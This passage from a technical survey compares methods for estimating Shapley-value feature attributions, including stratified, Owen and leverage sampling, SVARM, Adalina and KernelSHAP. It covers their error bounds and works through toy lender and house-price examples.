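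We can apply the Berry–Esseen theorem to the toy lender because it is small. For x1 the variance of the credits is 143/576, or about 0.25, and the central limit theorem suggests that 382 orderings give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. With the best known constant, about 0.47, the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees a confidence of only about 90%. That guarantee is still useful, so Maleki and colleagues go too far in calling the error "unquantifiable" when something is known about the credits. The word fits much better for models with rare, large contributions, such as the lender who refuses anyone with at least one warning sign, where the interval usually runs from 0 to 0.

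Practitioners use these intervals anyway, which reduces the number of orderings they need and avoids having to know r. The 382 orderings are about an eighth of the 2,952 that Hoeffding's inequality requires with r = 2. For x2, whose credits have a variance of 0.08, the central limit theorem suggests only 118. A model that predicts house prices has no obvious maximum output, so there may be no r to put into Hoeffding's formula, but anyone can compute s. *Climate-model factor separation* reports intervals of this kind and refers readers who want more to the bounds of Maleki and colleagues.

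### Letting the observed variance decide when to stop

Hoeffding's inequality asks for the same number of orderings whether the credits are spread over the whole range or nearly all zero. Maleki and colleagues give a bound for the second case in which the error grows with √r instead of r. Its constants are unspecified, however, so one cannot use it to choose m. (They also present it as a trade-off that shrinks more slowly with m. This comes from a slip, since they describe Hoeffding's error as proportional to r/m when their own formula gives r/√m.)

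Empirical Bernstein inequalities are a usable alternative. They combine the observed standard deviation s with the range. In one standard version, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

s · √(2 ln(3/δ)/m) + 3r · ln(3/δ)/m.

The first term resembles the central-limit interval. The second makes the guarantee hold for finite m, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so it soon has little effect. The sample sizes below assume r = 2, ε = δ = 0.05 and an s² equal to the true variance.

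| Variance of the credits | Orderings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 492 |
| 0.08 (x2 in the toy lender) | 989 |
| 0.25 (x1 in the toy lender) | 1,650 |
| 1 (the maximum) | 4,201 |

All but the last are below Hoeffding's 2,952. One does not have to know the variance in advance and can sample until the bound falls below ε.

A stopping rule must account for the number of times the error bound is checked. If each check has a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound, the chance that at least one of many checks is wrong can be far above 5%. A simple remedy is to give the t-th check a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), since these probabilities add up to at most δ however long the sampling continues. Checking only when the number of orderings has doubled keeps t small. Stopping as soon as a central-limit interval is short enough runs into the same problem, and the interval may also be short only because the sample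 standard deviation s happened to be too low.

### Stratifying by coalition size

Since a random ordering makes every coalition size equally likely, the Shapley value is a plain average over coalition sizes,

φᵢ = (1/n) · (φᵢ,₀ + φᵢ,₁ + … + φᵢ,ₙ₋₁),

where φᵢ,ₖ is the mean marginal contribution of i to coalitions of k features. Ordering sampling leaves the sizes to chance. Stratified sampling takes a set number of draws from each size, estimates every φᵢ,ₖ separately and averages the results.

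The variance of a single credit is the average variance within a size plus the variance of the φᵢ,ₖ between sizes. Giving every size the same number of draws removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged, so stratifying this way never increases the variance. How much it helps depends on the model. For x1 in the toy lender, the means for sizes 0, 1 and 2 hardly differ (3/8, 1/2 and 1/2), and stratifying removes 1.4% of the variance. For x2 it removes 4.5%.

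Sampling by coalition size works much better for a lender who refuses anyone with at least six of ten warning signs. Suppose the applicant has all ten and the baseline has none. A feature changes the output only when exactly five others come before it, so its contribution depends only on the size of the coalition. One draw per size, ten in all, gives the exact score of 1/10. Sampling orderings instead would take about 140 orderings to reach a standard error of 0.025.

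When values vary more within some sizes than others, the variance of the estimate is smallest if the number of draws from each size is proportional to the standard deviation within it, which one can estimate from a pilot sample. Burgess and Chapman (2021) avoid a separate pilot by using a bound based on the variances observed so far to choose which size to sample from next.

Others fix the allocation in advance, but they disagree on whether larger coalitions should get more draws. Maleki and colleagues consider games in which v(S) lies between two multiples of the size of S. Contributions can then vary more in larger coalitions, so they make the number of draws for coalitions of size k proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3). Wu and colleagues recommend fewer draws for larger coalitions, proportional to 1/(k + 1) or 1/√(k + 1), because adding one example to a large training set barely changes the trained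 model.

In tests with logistic regression on nine datasets, with 100 training examples and 150 draws for each, Wu and colleagues found that stratifying with equal numbers of draws at each size made the variance 16 to 25 times smaller than ordering sampling did. The 1/(k + 1) rule made it 22 to 43 times smaller. The comparison somewhat favors stratifying, because each stratified draw requires training two new models, while a pass through an ordering trains about one per example. This difference accounts for only a factor of two, so most of the gain is real. The gain is large because the first few training examples raise accuracy far more than later ones, so the means differ greatly between sizes. The features of a finished model need not behave this way, as the toy lender shows.

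These methods perform better than their guarantees imply. For 100 players, the sample size that Wu and colleagues derive for their 1/(k + 1) rule is about 31 times what ordering sampling needs for the same ε and δ. Maleki and colleagues bound the error for each coalition size separately and add up the bounds, which ignores that errors for different sizes partly cancel. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole weighted sum gives a tighter bound. If rₖ is the range of contributions to coalitions of size k and the draws are proportional to rₖ, the usual formula gives the total number of draws required, with r replaced by the average of the rₖ. When the range grows in proportion to k + 1, this average is about half the maximum, so the number of draws falls to about a quarter.

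### Owen sampling and its bias

Another way to organize the sampling uses a result that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Let each feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The order of arrival is then a uniformly random ordering. If feature i arrives at time q, each other feature has already arrived with probability q. So if eᵢ(q) is the expected marginal contribution of i to a coalition that every other feature joins independently with probability q, then

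φᵢ = ∫₀¹ eᵢ(q) dq.

Owen derived this from the game's multilinear extension, which gives the expected value of v when each player joins with its own probability.

Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, turned the integral into an algorithm called Owen sampling. It takes evenly spaced values of q from 0 to 1, draws two random coalitions at each, and averages the marginal contributions. A second version also uses the complement of every coalition, a form of paired sampling. In their experiments with neural networks, the estimates varied less than those from ordering sampling. The software library shapiq now includes the method.

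Chen and colleagues reported that Owen sampling is biased but did not prove it. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) prove it in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, using a game in which any two of three players win, as with the voters who have 49, 49 and 2 votes. A voter is pivotal if exactly one of the other two has arrived. If each of them has arrived with probability q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals 0, 1/2 and 0 on the grid 0, 1/2, 1. Owen sampling on this grid therefore gives each voter 1/6 on average, while the true value is 1/3. Drawing more coalitions at the same three points does not remove the bias.

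The bias arises because the two endpoints get as much weight as any other point, although each represents half as much of the interval. The coalition is always empty at q = 0 and always contains every other player at q = 1, so these two coalitions are sampled too often. A finer grid reduces the bias, which in the voting game is 1/(3(Q − 1)) for a grid of Q points. With 101 points, the bias is 0.003, about a tenth of the typical sampling error when two coalitions are drawn at each point. This is consistent with Okhrati and Lipani's proof that their estimates converge to the true values as the grid gets finer and the number of draws grows, and it helps explain why a biased method did well in tests.

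A more accurate integration rule can reduce the bias. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), Mitchell and colleagues used the trapezoid rule, which halves the weight of the endpoints. For the voters on three points it gives 1/4, which is closer but still wrong. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses Simpson's rule, which gives exactly 1/3. Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials up to degree three, and eᵢ(q) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so the bias vanishes for up to four features but can remain with more. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have all of 50 warning signs, and the baseline has none. Each feature then has eᵢ(q) = q⁴⁹ and a score of 0.02. On 21 points, the number Liu and colleagues use for more than 20 features, Simpson's rule gives 0.0223 even with exact values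 of eᵢ(q). Plain Owen sampling on the same grid averages 0.052.

Pollmann and Staudacher remove the bias. They start from a proposal by Chen and colleagues to draw q at random instead of from a grid. This is unbiased, but it produces each coalition with exactly its Shapley weight, so drawing coalitions directly with those weights would work just as well. It also loses the even spacing that made Owen sampling accurate. Pollmann and Staudacher's first method restores the spacing by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and drawing one random q from each. Their second method drops q and stratifies by coalition size. They prove that its variance is no higher than that of the first, provided that every size gets about the same number of draws. In the first method, a random q only makes some sizes more likely than others, so part of the variance between sizes remains.

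They compared the methods on two games, with 100 and 50 players, and on three trained models with 8 to 13 features, using the average input as a fixed baseline. Dividing the interval did about as well as Owen sampling, and stratifying by coalition size had the lowest error in all five cases. They concluded that the multilinear extension offers no advantage over sampling coalitions directly when the model is a black box. But stratifying needs enough queries to cover every size for every player. In the 100-player game, it often left some player without a draw at some size until the budget reached about 70,000 evaluations of v, and below that budget only the other methods were reliable.

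## Reusing each model evaluation for every feature

Ordering sampling uses n + 1 queries to compute one credit per feature, but each credit depends on only two of those queries. A coalition's value carries information about every feature, because each feature is either in the coalition or not. Some estimators therefore write a feature's score as the average value of coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't, so one evaluated coalition can update all n estimates.

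### The Banzhaf value

The idea is simplest for the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ over S not containing i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in 1946 to measure voting power, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later. Its weights are equal, so βᵢ is the average of v over coalitions with i minus the average over coalitions without i. In the toy lender, the four coalitions with x1 have values 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, which average 30/32. The four without x1 have values 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, which average 15/32. The Banzhaf value of x1 is therefore 30/32 − 15/32 = 15/32.

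The Banzhaf value violates efficiency. For example, the toy lender's three scores add up to 21/32 rather than 5/8. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use the Banzhaf value to score training examples and argue that the total hardly matters when people only need a ranking. A bank that wants scores with the right total still needs the Shapley value.

Their estimator has two steps.

1. Build m coalitions by flipping a fair coin for each feature, and evaluate each coalition once.
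2. For each feature, average the values of the coalitions that contain it and subtract the average of the others.

Wang and Jia call this maximum sample reuse. It works because the coin flips for the other features do not depend on whether feature i is in the coalition, so the coalitions with i and those without it are both fair samples. Suppose the flips produce the coalitions {1}, {2,3}, {1,2} and the empty coalition, with values 3/4, 1/2, 1 and 3/8. The estimates are 7/16 for x1, 3/16 for x2 and −5/24 for x3. The estimate for x3 is negative even though adding x3 never lowers v, an error that averaging marginal contributions could not produce.

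If v lies between 0 and 1, the chance that any of the n estimates misses by ε or more is at most 5n · exp(−mε²/32). It is therefore enough to have

m ≥ 32 · ln(5n/δ) / ε².

For 50 features and ε = δ = 0.05, reusing each evaluation for every feature requires 109,021 evaluations. Sampling marginal contributions separately for each feature requires about 608,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The paper's formula gives a quarter of this because it uses a range of 1 instead of 2 for the marginal contributions. With fewer than ten features, separate sampling has the better bound.

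As in ordering sampling, a single query with a fresh random background can replace each exact v(S), and the same bound applies.

### Why Shapley weights are harder

Under Shapley weights, every coalition size must be equally likely among the coalitions that contain feature i, and also among those that don't. A random coalition of size s contains i with probability s/n, so the probability of drawing size s must be proportional to 1/s to meet the first requirement and to 1/(n − s) to meet the second. With three or more features, no single distribution meets both.

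One could draw coalitions with coin flips anyway and multiply their values by correction factors, but the factors can be enormous. For 24 players, a contribution to the empty coalition needs a factor of 2²³/24, or about 350,000. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, tested such an estimator and saw sudden jumps in its error, which they attribute to these factors. (They print 2²⁴/24, twice the correct figure.)

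*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) uses two distributions instead. Its algorithm, SVARM, keeps a "with" mean and a "without" mean for each feature.

1. Spend 2n evaluations on a warm-up that gives every mean one value.
2. Draw a size from 1 to n with probability proportional to 1/s, then a random coalition of that size. Evaluate it and update the "with" means of its members.
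3. Draw a size from 0 to n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(n − s), then a random coalition of that size. Evaluate it and update the "without" means of the features outside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then subtract each feature's "without" mean from its "with" mean.

For x1 in the toy lender, the two means converge to 11/12 and 11/24, and their difference is the SHAP score of 11/24.

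Each coalition updates only some of the features. With Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, a coalition from step 2 contains a given feature with probability 1/Hₙ. For 50 features Hₙ is about 4.5, so a coalition updates 11 of them on average. With T evaluations in total, the estimates are unbiased and satisfy

Var(φ̂ᵢ) ≤ 2Hₙ · (σ₊² + σ₋²) / (T − 2n),

where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the coalition values with and without feature i.

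### What reuse costs

This bound depends on the variances of v itself, whereas the error of ordering sampling depends on how much the marginal contributions vary. Suppose a model prices houses by adding $200,000 for a good location and $5,000 for a garage to a base price, and the baseline house has neither. The garage adds $5,000 to every coalition, so a single marginal contribution gives its exact score. Maximum sample reuse compares average prices with and without the garage, and both averages depend on how many of the sampled coalitions happen to include the location. With 1,000 coalitions, the standard error is about $6,300, which is larger than the garage's score.

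Kolpaczki and colleagues point out that SVARM's variance bound grows like log n for a given budget, while the bound for ordering sampling grows like n. This comparison assumes that the variances stay fixed as n grows, but marginal contributions often shrink when more features share the outcome. Take a 0/1 model in which switching a feature to the applicant's value never lowers the output. Each pass through an ordering then gives a credit of 1 to at most one feature, so the variances of the n credits add up to at most 1. With 50 features and 10,000 queries, the average variance of the ordering-sampling estimates is at most about 0.0001, while SVARM's bound can reach 0.00045.

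A large constant in the model's output, such as a base price of $500,000 for the house, also increases the error of some estimators. The constant raises the "with" and "without" averages equally, so it cancels if each sum is divided by the number of coalitions in it. But some methods divide by the expected number, m/2 for the Banzhaf value, because this needs only one running total per feature and is easier to analyze. If 510 of the 1,000 coalitions contain the garage, the base price is added 510 times and subtracted 490 times, so it doesn't fully cancel. Dividing by the expected number raises the garage's standard error from $6,300 to about $39,000.

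Centring the coalition values, which means subtracting the same number from each, leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. Using the average price as that number brings the standard error back to about $6,300, but the noise from the location remains.

Centring also improves the guarantees. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from each value and dividing by the expected number makes the Banzhaf estimate an average of independent terms between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 · ln(2n/δ)/ε² evaluations are then enough. For 50 features, this reduces the number of evaluations from 109,021 to 6,081.

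### A separate mean for each coalition size

Coalitions of the same size tend to have similar values, so part of the spread in v disappears if one compares only coalitions of matching sizes. Stratified SVARM does this by keeping a "with" mean and a "without" mean for each feature at each size. The score is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ from k = 0 to n − 1 of [ mean with i at size k + 1 − mean without i at size k ].

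Because the sizes are now separate, the algorithm can sample them in any proportions without introducing bias. Every coalition updates one mean for each of the n features. Sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n have only 2n + 2 coalitions in total, so the algorithm evaluates all of these and samples only the sizes in between. For 50 features, the exact calculations and the warm-up together take about 500 evaluations.

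Stratified SVARM's variance bound has the same form as SVARM's, but it uses the variance of coalition values within each size. For the lender who refuses anyone with at least six of ten warning signs, all coalitions of a given size have the same value when the baseline has no signs. These variances are therefore zero, and Stratified SVARM gives the exact scores as soon as its warm-up ends, while SVARM still has sampling error.

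Kolpaczki and colleagues tested SVARM and Stratified SVARM on explanations of a movie-review classifier, an image classifier and an income predictor, each with 14 features so that they could compute exact scores. SVARM rarely matched the stratified version. A variant of Stratified SVARM that never evaluates the same coalition twice performed about as well as KernelSHAP, which fits the scores by weighted regression, and both beat all other methods. Kolpaczki and colleagues expect reusing evaluations to help more when there are more features, but they could not check this on real models because the exact scores would take too long to compute.

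Li and Yu use nearly the same procedure, but draw coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). They also show that the stored means can be reused to compute other scores without new evaluations. Weighting the sizes equally gives Shapley values, and weighting each size by its share of all coalitions gives Banzhaf values. Any other score that weights marginal contributions by coalition size can be computed the same way, so they call the method one-sample-fits-all.

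Their guarantee concerns the total error, the square root of Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)². If |v| is at most C, the total error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ after

4nC²D · ln(8n²/δ) / ε²

evaluations. For the Shapley value, D is the square of the sum of 1/√(s(n − s)) over the sampled sizes and never exceeds π², so the number of evaluations grows like n log n. For the Banzhaf value the same samples need an extra factor of √n, because they cover all sizes while Banzhaf weights concentrate near n/2. Choosing the size probabilities for the Banzhaf value alone removes this factor.

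The theorem restricts ε so tightly that, for 50 features and C = 1, it covers only total errors below about 0.006. Li and Yu note that fixing the number of draws for each mean in advance removes this restriction.

In the experiments, the method estimated the Shapley value with the lowest error in every comparison. Most of the players were training examples or belonged to artificial games.

### Adalina: centring with linear memory

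Keeping a mean for every feature at every size takes memory proportional to n². For 3,072 features, that is about 19 million means, plus a counter for each. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) stores only two lists of n numbers and a running average.

The starting point is the version of one-sample-fits-all that divides by expected counts. Let qₛ be the probability of drawing size s, again proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)) but now for every size from 1 to n − 1. For the Shapley value, each sampled coalition S of size s adds v(S)/(qₛ · s) to the total of each member and subtracts v(S)/(qₛ · (n − s)) from the total of every other feature. Dividing the totals by the number of draws T and adding (v(all features) − v(∅))/n to each gives unbiased estimates. Each draw adds v(S)/qₛ across the members and subtracts the same amount across the other features, so the estimates always add up to v(all features)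 − v(∅).

Dividing by expected counts makes these estimates sensitive to a constant offset. If one first subtracts a number γ from every sampled value, the expected total squared error is at most

n · D · E[ (v(S) − γ)² ] / T,

where the expectation is over the sampled coalitions. The best γ is the average of v(S), which nobody knows in advance. But the algorithm draws coalitions from the very distribution that defines this average, so the mean of the values it has already seen is a good estimate. Adalina (Adaptive Linear Approximation) tracks this mean, along with each feature's average weight, and makes the correction at the end without new evaluations.

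For the toy lender with exact coalition values, the six coalitions of sizes 1 and 2 are equally likely and have an average value of 17/24. Using this average as γ lowers the expected total squared error from 3.22/T to 0.21/T. Estimating γ from the same draws introduces a slight bias, multiplying the sampled part of each score by 1 − 1/T. With 10,000 evaluations, this is a reduction of 0.01%.

Li and colleagues prove that the total error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ after 36nC²D · ln(4/δ)/ε² evaluations. They avoid the extra factor of log n by bounding the whole list of errors at once instead of applying a union bound to the features. However, the constant 36 is so large that, for δ = 0.05, this bound is lower than one-sample-fits-all's only above roughly 29 million features. The method's practical advantages are its lower memory use and automatic centring.

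The experiments compared Adalina with other linear-memory methods on tree models trained on twelve datasets, with 32 to 3,072 features. Fast algorithms can compute exact scores for trees, so each estimate's error was measured relative to the size of the exact scores. Each estimate used 1,000 evaluations per feature, or fewer for the three largest datasets. Adalina did consistently well on Banzhaf-type scores and other alternatives to the Shapley value. For the Shapley value itself, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes much better.

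A likely reason is that this version can subtract an amount proportional to the coalition's size. Any function of size alone gives every feature the same Shapley value, so subtracting it does not change the sampled part of the scores. Coalition values often rise or fall steadily as more features take their values from x, and subtracting a constant does not remove that trend. In the toy lender, subtracting the average value for each size instead of a single average lowers the error by a further 45%.

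### The guarantees side by side

The table assumes outputs between 0 and 1, centred for the last two methods so that C = 1/2. Typical error is the total error divided by √n. V is σ₊² + σ₋² in SVARM, and the sum of the corresponding within-size variances divided by n in Stratified SVARM. The examples use 50 features, ε = δ = 0.05 and the largest possible variances.

| Method and score | Guarantee with probability 1 − δ | Evaluations needed | Example | Assumptions |
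|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse, Banzhaf | Every score within ε | 32 · ln(5n/δ)/ε² | 109,021 | Bounded values |
| SVARM, Shapley | One given score within ε | 2HₙV/(δε²), plus warm-up | 36,094 | A limit on the variances |
| Stratified SVARM, Shapley | One given score within ε | 2 · ln(n) · V/(δε²), plus warm-up | About 30,000 | A limit on the within-size variances |
| One-sample-fits-all, Shapley | Typical error at most ε | 4C²D · ln(8n²/δ)/ε² | About 31,000 | Bounded values, draws fixed in advance |
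| Adalina, Shapley | Typical error at most ε | 36C²D · ln(4/δ)/ε² | About 117,000 | Bounded values |

The SVARM figures come from Chebyshev's inequality and grow like 1/δ, so applying a union bound to all 50 features would raise the 36,094 evaluations to about 1.8 million. Kolpaczki and colleagues also prove a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which puts all 50 scores within 0.05 of their true values after about 216,000 evaluations. Ordering sampling needs 310,131 evaluations for the same guarantee.

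## Estimating Shapley values by weighted regression

In the house-price example, averaging 1,000 coalition values left a standard error of $6,300 on the score of a garage worth $5,000, because the location added noise. Regression avoids this noise by estimating both scores together. The two scores must add up to $205,000, and a house with only the garage costs $5,000 more than the base price. Only scores of $5,000 for the garage and $200,000 for the location fit both facts in an additive formula, so one coalition besides the empty and full ones is enough to find the exact scores.

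### The Shapley value as a least-squares solution

Suppose we try to predict v(S) by starting from v(∅) and adding a number aᵢ for each feature in S. Most games are not additive, so no choice of numbers fits every coalition. In 1988, Charnes, Golany and colleagues linked the Shapley values to a best fit of this kind. The Shapley values minimize

Σ over S of w(|S|) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of aᵢ ]²,

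where S runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, subject to a₁ + … + aₙ = v(all features) − v(∅). With C(n,s) for the number of coalitions of size s, the weights are

w(s) = 1 / ( C(n,s) · s · (n − s) ).

This formula would divide by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Their weight is in effect infinite, and the constraint makes the fit match them exactly.

In the toy lender, all six remaining coalitions have weight 1/6, and the scores must add up to 5/8. Coalition {1} raises v by 3/8, so its squared error is (a₁ − 3/8)². Coalition {2,3} raises v by 1/8, and the constraint turns a₂ + a₃ into 5/8 − a₁, so its squared error is (a₁ − 1/2)². Treating the other four the same way gives 1/6 of

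(a₁ − 3/8)² + (a₁ − 1/2)² + (a₂ − 1/8)² + a₂² + (a₃ − 1/8)² + a₃².

Without the constraint, the minimum is at 7/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 9/16. This is 1/16 short of the required total. Raising any of the three numbers by the same amount increases the weighted error equally, so the missing 1/16 is split evenly and each number gets 1/48. The result is 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, as before.

This was easy because the expression contains no products such as a₁a₂. Musco and Witter prove that the weights have this effect for every n. Apart from terms that the constraint fixes, the quadratic part of the objective is just (a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n. One can therefore solve for each number separately. With T for the required total, the solution is

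φᵢ = T/n + Σ over S of w(|S|) · (n·[i in S] − |S|) · ( v(S) − v(∅) ),

where [i in S] is 1 if S contains i and 0 otherwise. If S contains i, its multiplier is w(s)(n − s) = 1/(n·C(n−1, s−1)), which is the Shapley weight for i joining the rest of S. If S lacks i, the multiplier is minus the Shapley weight for i joining S. The term T/n supplies the empty and full coalitions.

### KernelSHAP

The sum still has 2ⁿ − 2 terms, so KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, solves the same problem on a sample of those terms.

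1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw m coalitions with probability proportional to w. This means drawing a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then a random coalition of that size.
3. Evaluate the draws and find the additive fit with the smallest total squared error and the right sum. Each draw counts equally, because the weights already determined how often it appears.

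With 50 features, 23% of the draws have size 1 or 49, and only 0.9% have size 25.

Suppose the draws for the toy lender are {1}, {2} and {1,3}. Their squared errors are (a₁ − 3/8)², (a₂ − 1/8)² and a₂², so the least-squares estimates of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 3/8, 1/16 and 3/16.

If every draw were {1} or {2,3}, the data would determine a₁ but not how to divide the remainder between a₂ and a₃. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that such a failure has positive probability for any number of draws. When it occurs, the estimate is not unique, so one cannot call KernelSHAP unbiased. The objection is mostly formal, because with ten draws for the toy lender, the chance of such a failure is about 1 in 20,000.

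Bounding the error was a more serious problem, and it stayed open for years. The formula for a regression estimate divides one random quantity by another. The numerator combines the sampled values with the coalitions' members, and the denominator (a matrix, when there are several features) records how often features appear together. Both come from the same draws, so their errors are correlated, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, suggest that these ratios are why earlier attempts at a proof failed. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared estimation algorithms in 2022.)

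Ian Covert and Su-In Lee avoided the problem by replacing the sampled denominator with its expected value, which is known exactly. The resulting estimator averages the explicit formula for φᵢ above over the draws. It is unbiased, but they found that it performed worse than KernelSHAP. The three draws above show how this can happen.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
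| KernelSHAP | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| Unbiased variant | 0.625 | −0.250 | 0.250 |

The unbiased variant is an averaging method, so it also has the garage problem. One can easily reduce the problem by first subtracting T/n from v(S) for each member of S. This doesn't change the estimates on average, but the same draws now give 0.417, −0.042 and 0.250. Chen and colleagues found that this subtraction improved the estimates in their experiments too.

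### Leverage scores

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Statisticians have a more principled way to decide which data points a regression can't afford to miss.

A point's leverage score is the amount by which the fitted value at that point moves when its measured value rises by 1. If a line is fitted to ten points, nine at position 0 and one at position 1, the slope cannot be estimated without the lone point, which has leverage 1. Each of the other nine matters little because eight more share its position, and each has leverage 1/9. The total is 2, the number of unknowns in a line. Leverage depends only on where the points are, so one can compute it before measuring anything, which is useful when each measurement is a model query that takes a lot of computation.

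In the Shapley regression, the data points are coalitions. There are far too many to compute their scores by the usual matrix formula, but renaming the features changes nothing about the problem, so leverage can depend only on a coalition's size. Musco and Witter find the value. After one uses the constraint to remove an unknown, the squared length of a coalition's row in the regression is w(s) · s(n − s)/n. The simple quadratic part, with its factor of 1/n, means that leverage is n times this length:

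w(s) · s(n − s) = 1/C(n,s).

The leverage scores of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1. There are n − 1 sizes, so the total is n − 1, which is also the number of free unknowns. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 50 features, each size gets about 2% of the draws.

Leverage SHAP samples coalitions according to their leverage scores and divides each term's weight by the probability of including it. It also pairs each coalition with its complement and never evaluates a coalition twice. To avoid listing all 2ⁿ coalitions, it first sets how many to sample of each size.

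### What the Leverage SHAP theorem bounds

For a constant failure probability δ, Leverage SHAP uses on the order of

n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

evaluations on average. For fixed ε and δ, this grows like n log n. With probability 1 − δ, the estimates have the right sum, and their weighted squared error as a fit to v is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. So the theorem directly bounds how well the estimates fit the coalition values. It does not directly bound their distance from the Shapley values.

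The second bound follows from the first. Call n times the smallest possible weighted squared error the misfit, ρ. Moving the numbers away from the Shapley values raises the weighted squared error by exactly 1/n of the squared distance moved. If it rises by at most a fraction ε of its minimum, then

Σ (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε · ρ.

The factor γ from the earlier guarantee is ρ divided by Σ(φᵢ − T/n)², the spread of the scores around their mean. For the toy lender, ρ is 0.013 and the spread is 0.094, so γ is 5/36, as found before. If all the scores are equal, γ is undefined, but the bound in terms of ρ still holds.

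The error limit in this guarantee shrinks with the misfit, unlike the limit for ordering sampling, which also needs on the order of n log n queries to get every score within a fixed ε. For an additive game, ρ is zero and the estimates are exact.

The theorem does not cover the released code. The code takes a fixed number of coalitions from each size to meet the budget exactly, while the proof assumes it includes each pair independently. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

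### Finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP itself

Chen and colleagues prove what they believe are the first such bounds for KernelSHAP. Their argument also covers Leverage SHAP and Covert and Lee's variant. They start by rewriting the regression so that the expected value of the random denominator is the identity matrix.

- With enough draws, the denominator is within 1/2 of the identity matrix. Dividing by it can then at most double an error. A version of Bernstein's inequality for matrices shows that the number of draws needed is of order n log(n/δ) for leverage sampling, and larger by a factor of log n for KernelSHAP.
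- What remains is a plain average of independent terms, whose mean is zero. Each term is proportional to a residual, the part of v(S) that the best additive fit leaves unexplained. Bounding the variance of this average gives the rest of the sample size, which grows like 1/(δε²) if ε limits the total error.

The same bounds hold for sampling without replacement. Here the method includes each coalition independently with its own probability, and m is the expected number of evaluations. Coalitions with an inclusion probability of 1 add no sampling error.

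The sampling probabilities determine how much each residual contributes to the variance. For 50 features, the table gives the factor that multiplies the squared residual of a subset of a given size. The third row uses the geometric mean of the first two sets of probabilities, which gives subset size s a probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), as in Li and Yu's one-sample-fits-all method.

| Sampling | Size 1 or 49 | Size 10 or 40 | Size 25 |
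|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP weights | 8.8 | 72 | 112 |
| Leverage scores | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Geometric mean | 19 | 55 | 68 |

KernelSHAP needs fewer draws than leverage sampling if the additive fit fails mainly for very small and very large coalitions, and more if it fails mainly for mid-sized ones. Here it can need 5.6 times fewer draws or 2.3 times more. As n grows, it needs more draws by a factor of at most order log n, but can need fewer by a factor of order n/log n. Chen and colleagues construct a model for which KernelSHAP's weights are clearly better, but leave open whether models used in practice behave that way.

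With the constants from their proof, we can compare leverage sampling with the averaging methods. For 50 features, a typical error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, the first step needs about 4,300 evaluations and the second about 63,000 · ρ, where ρ is the misfit. The larger of these is the number required. When ρ is 0.1, that is 6,300 evaluations, well below the roughly 31,000 for one-sample-fits-all. The two methods need about the same number when ρ is near 0.5. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, ρ can be as large as 9, which raises the bound to about 560,000.

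Users can't know ρ in advance, because it depends on all the coalition values. Chen and colleagues concede that users cannot evaluate their bounds. They suggest what they call a heuristic, which is to run the method with a small budget and a much larger one, and treat the difference between the results as the error of the small run. Since the error shrinks like 1/√m, one can then extrapolate to the error of the large run.

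### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The game that reaches the maximum misfit has v = 0 for the empty and full coalitions and v = 1 for all others. Every Shapley value is zero, so the additive fit is off by 1 on all those other coalitions. The regression becomes exact for this game if, whenever the sampler draws a coalition S, it also evaluates the complement of S, the coalition of all features not in S.

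For such a pair, the constraint fixes the sum of the two errors regardless of the aᵢ. Only the difference between the errors depends on the aᵢ, so the regression uses only the difference between v(S) and the value of the complement. In the game just described, these two values are always equal, so the estimates are all zero.

More generally, any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when S is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The 2026 paper on the OddSHAP estimator proves that only the odd part affects the Shapley values. The even part has no effect because a feature's contributions to it in an ordering and in the reversed ordering cancel. If feature i joins S in the original ordering, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the reversed one, which changes the even part by the same amount with the opposite sign.

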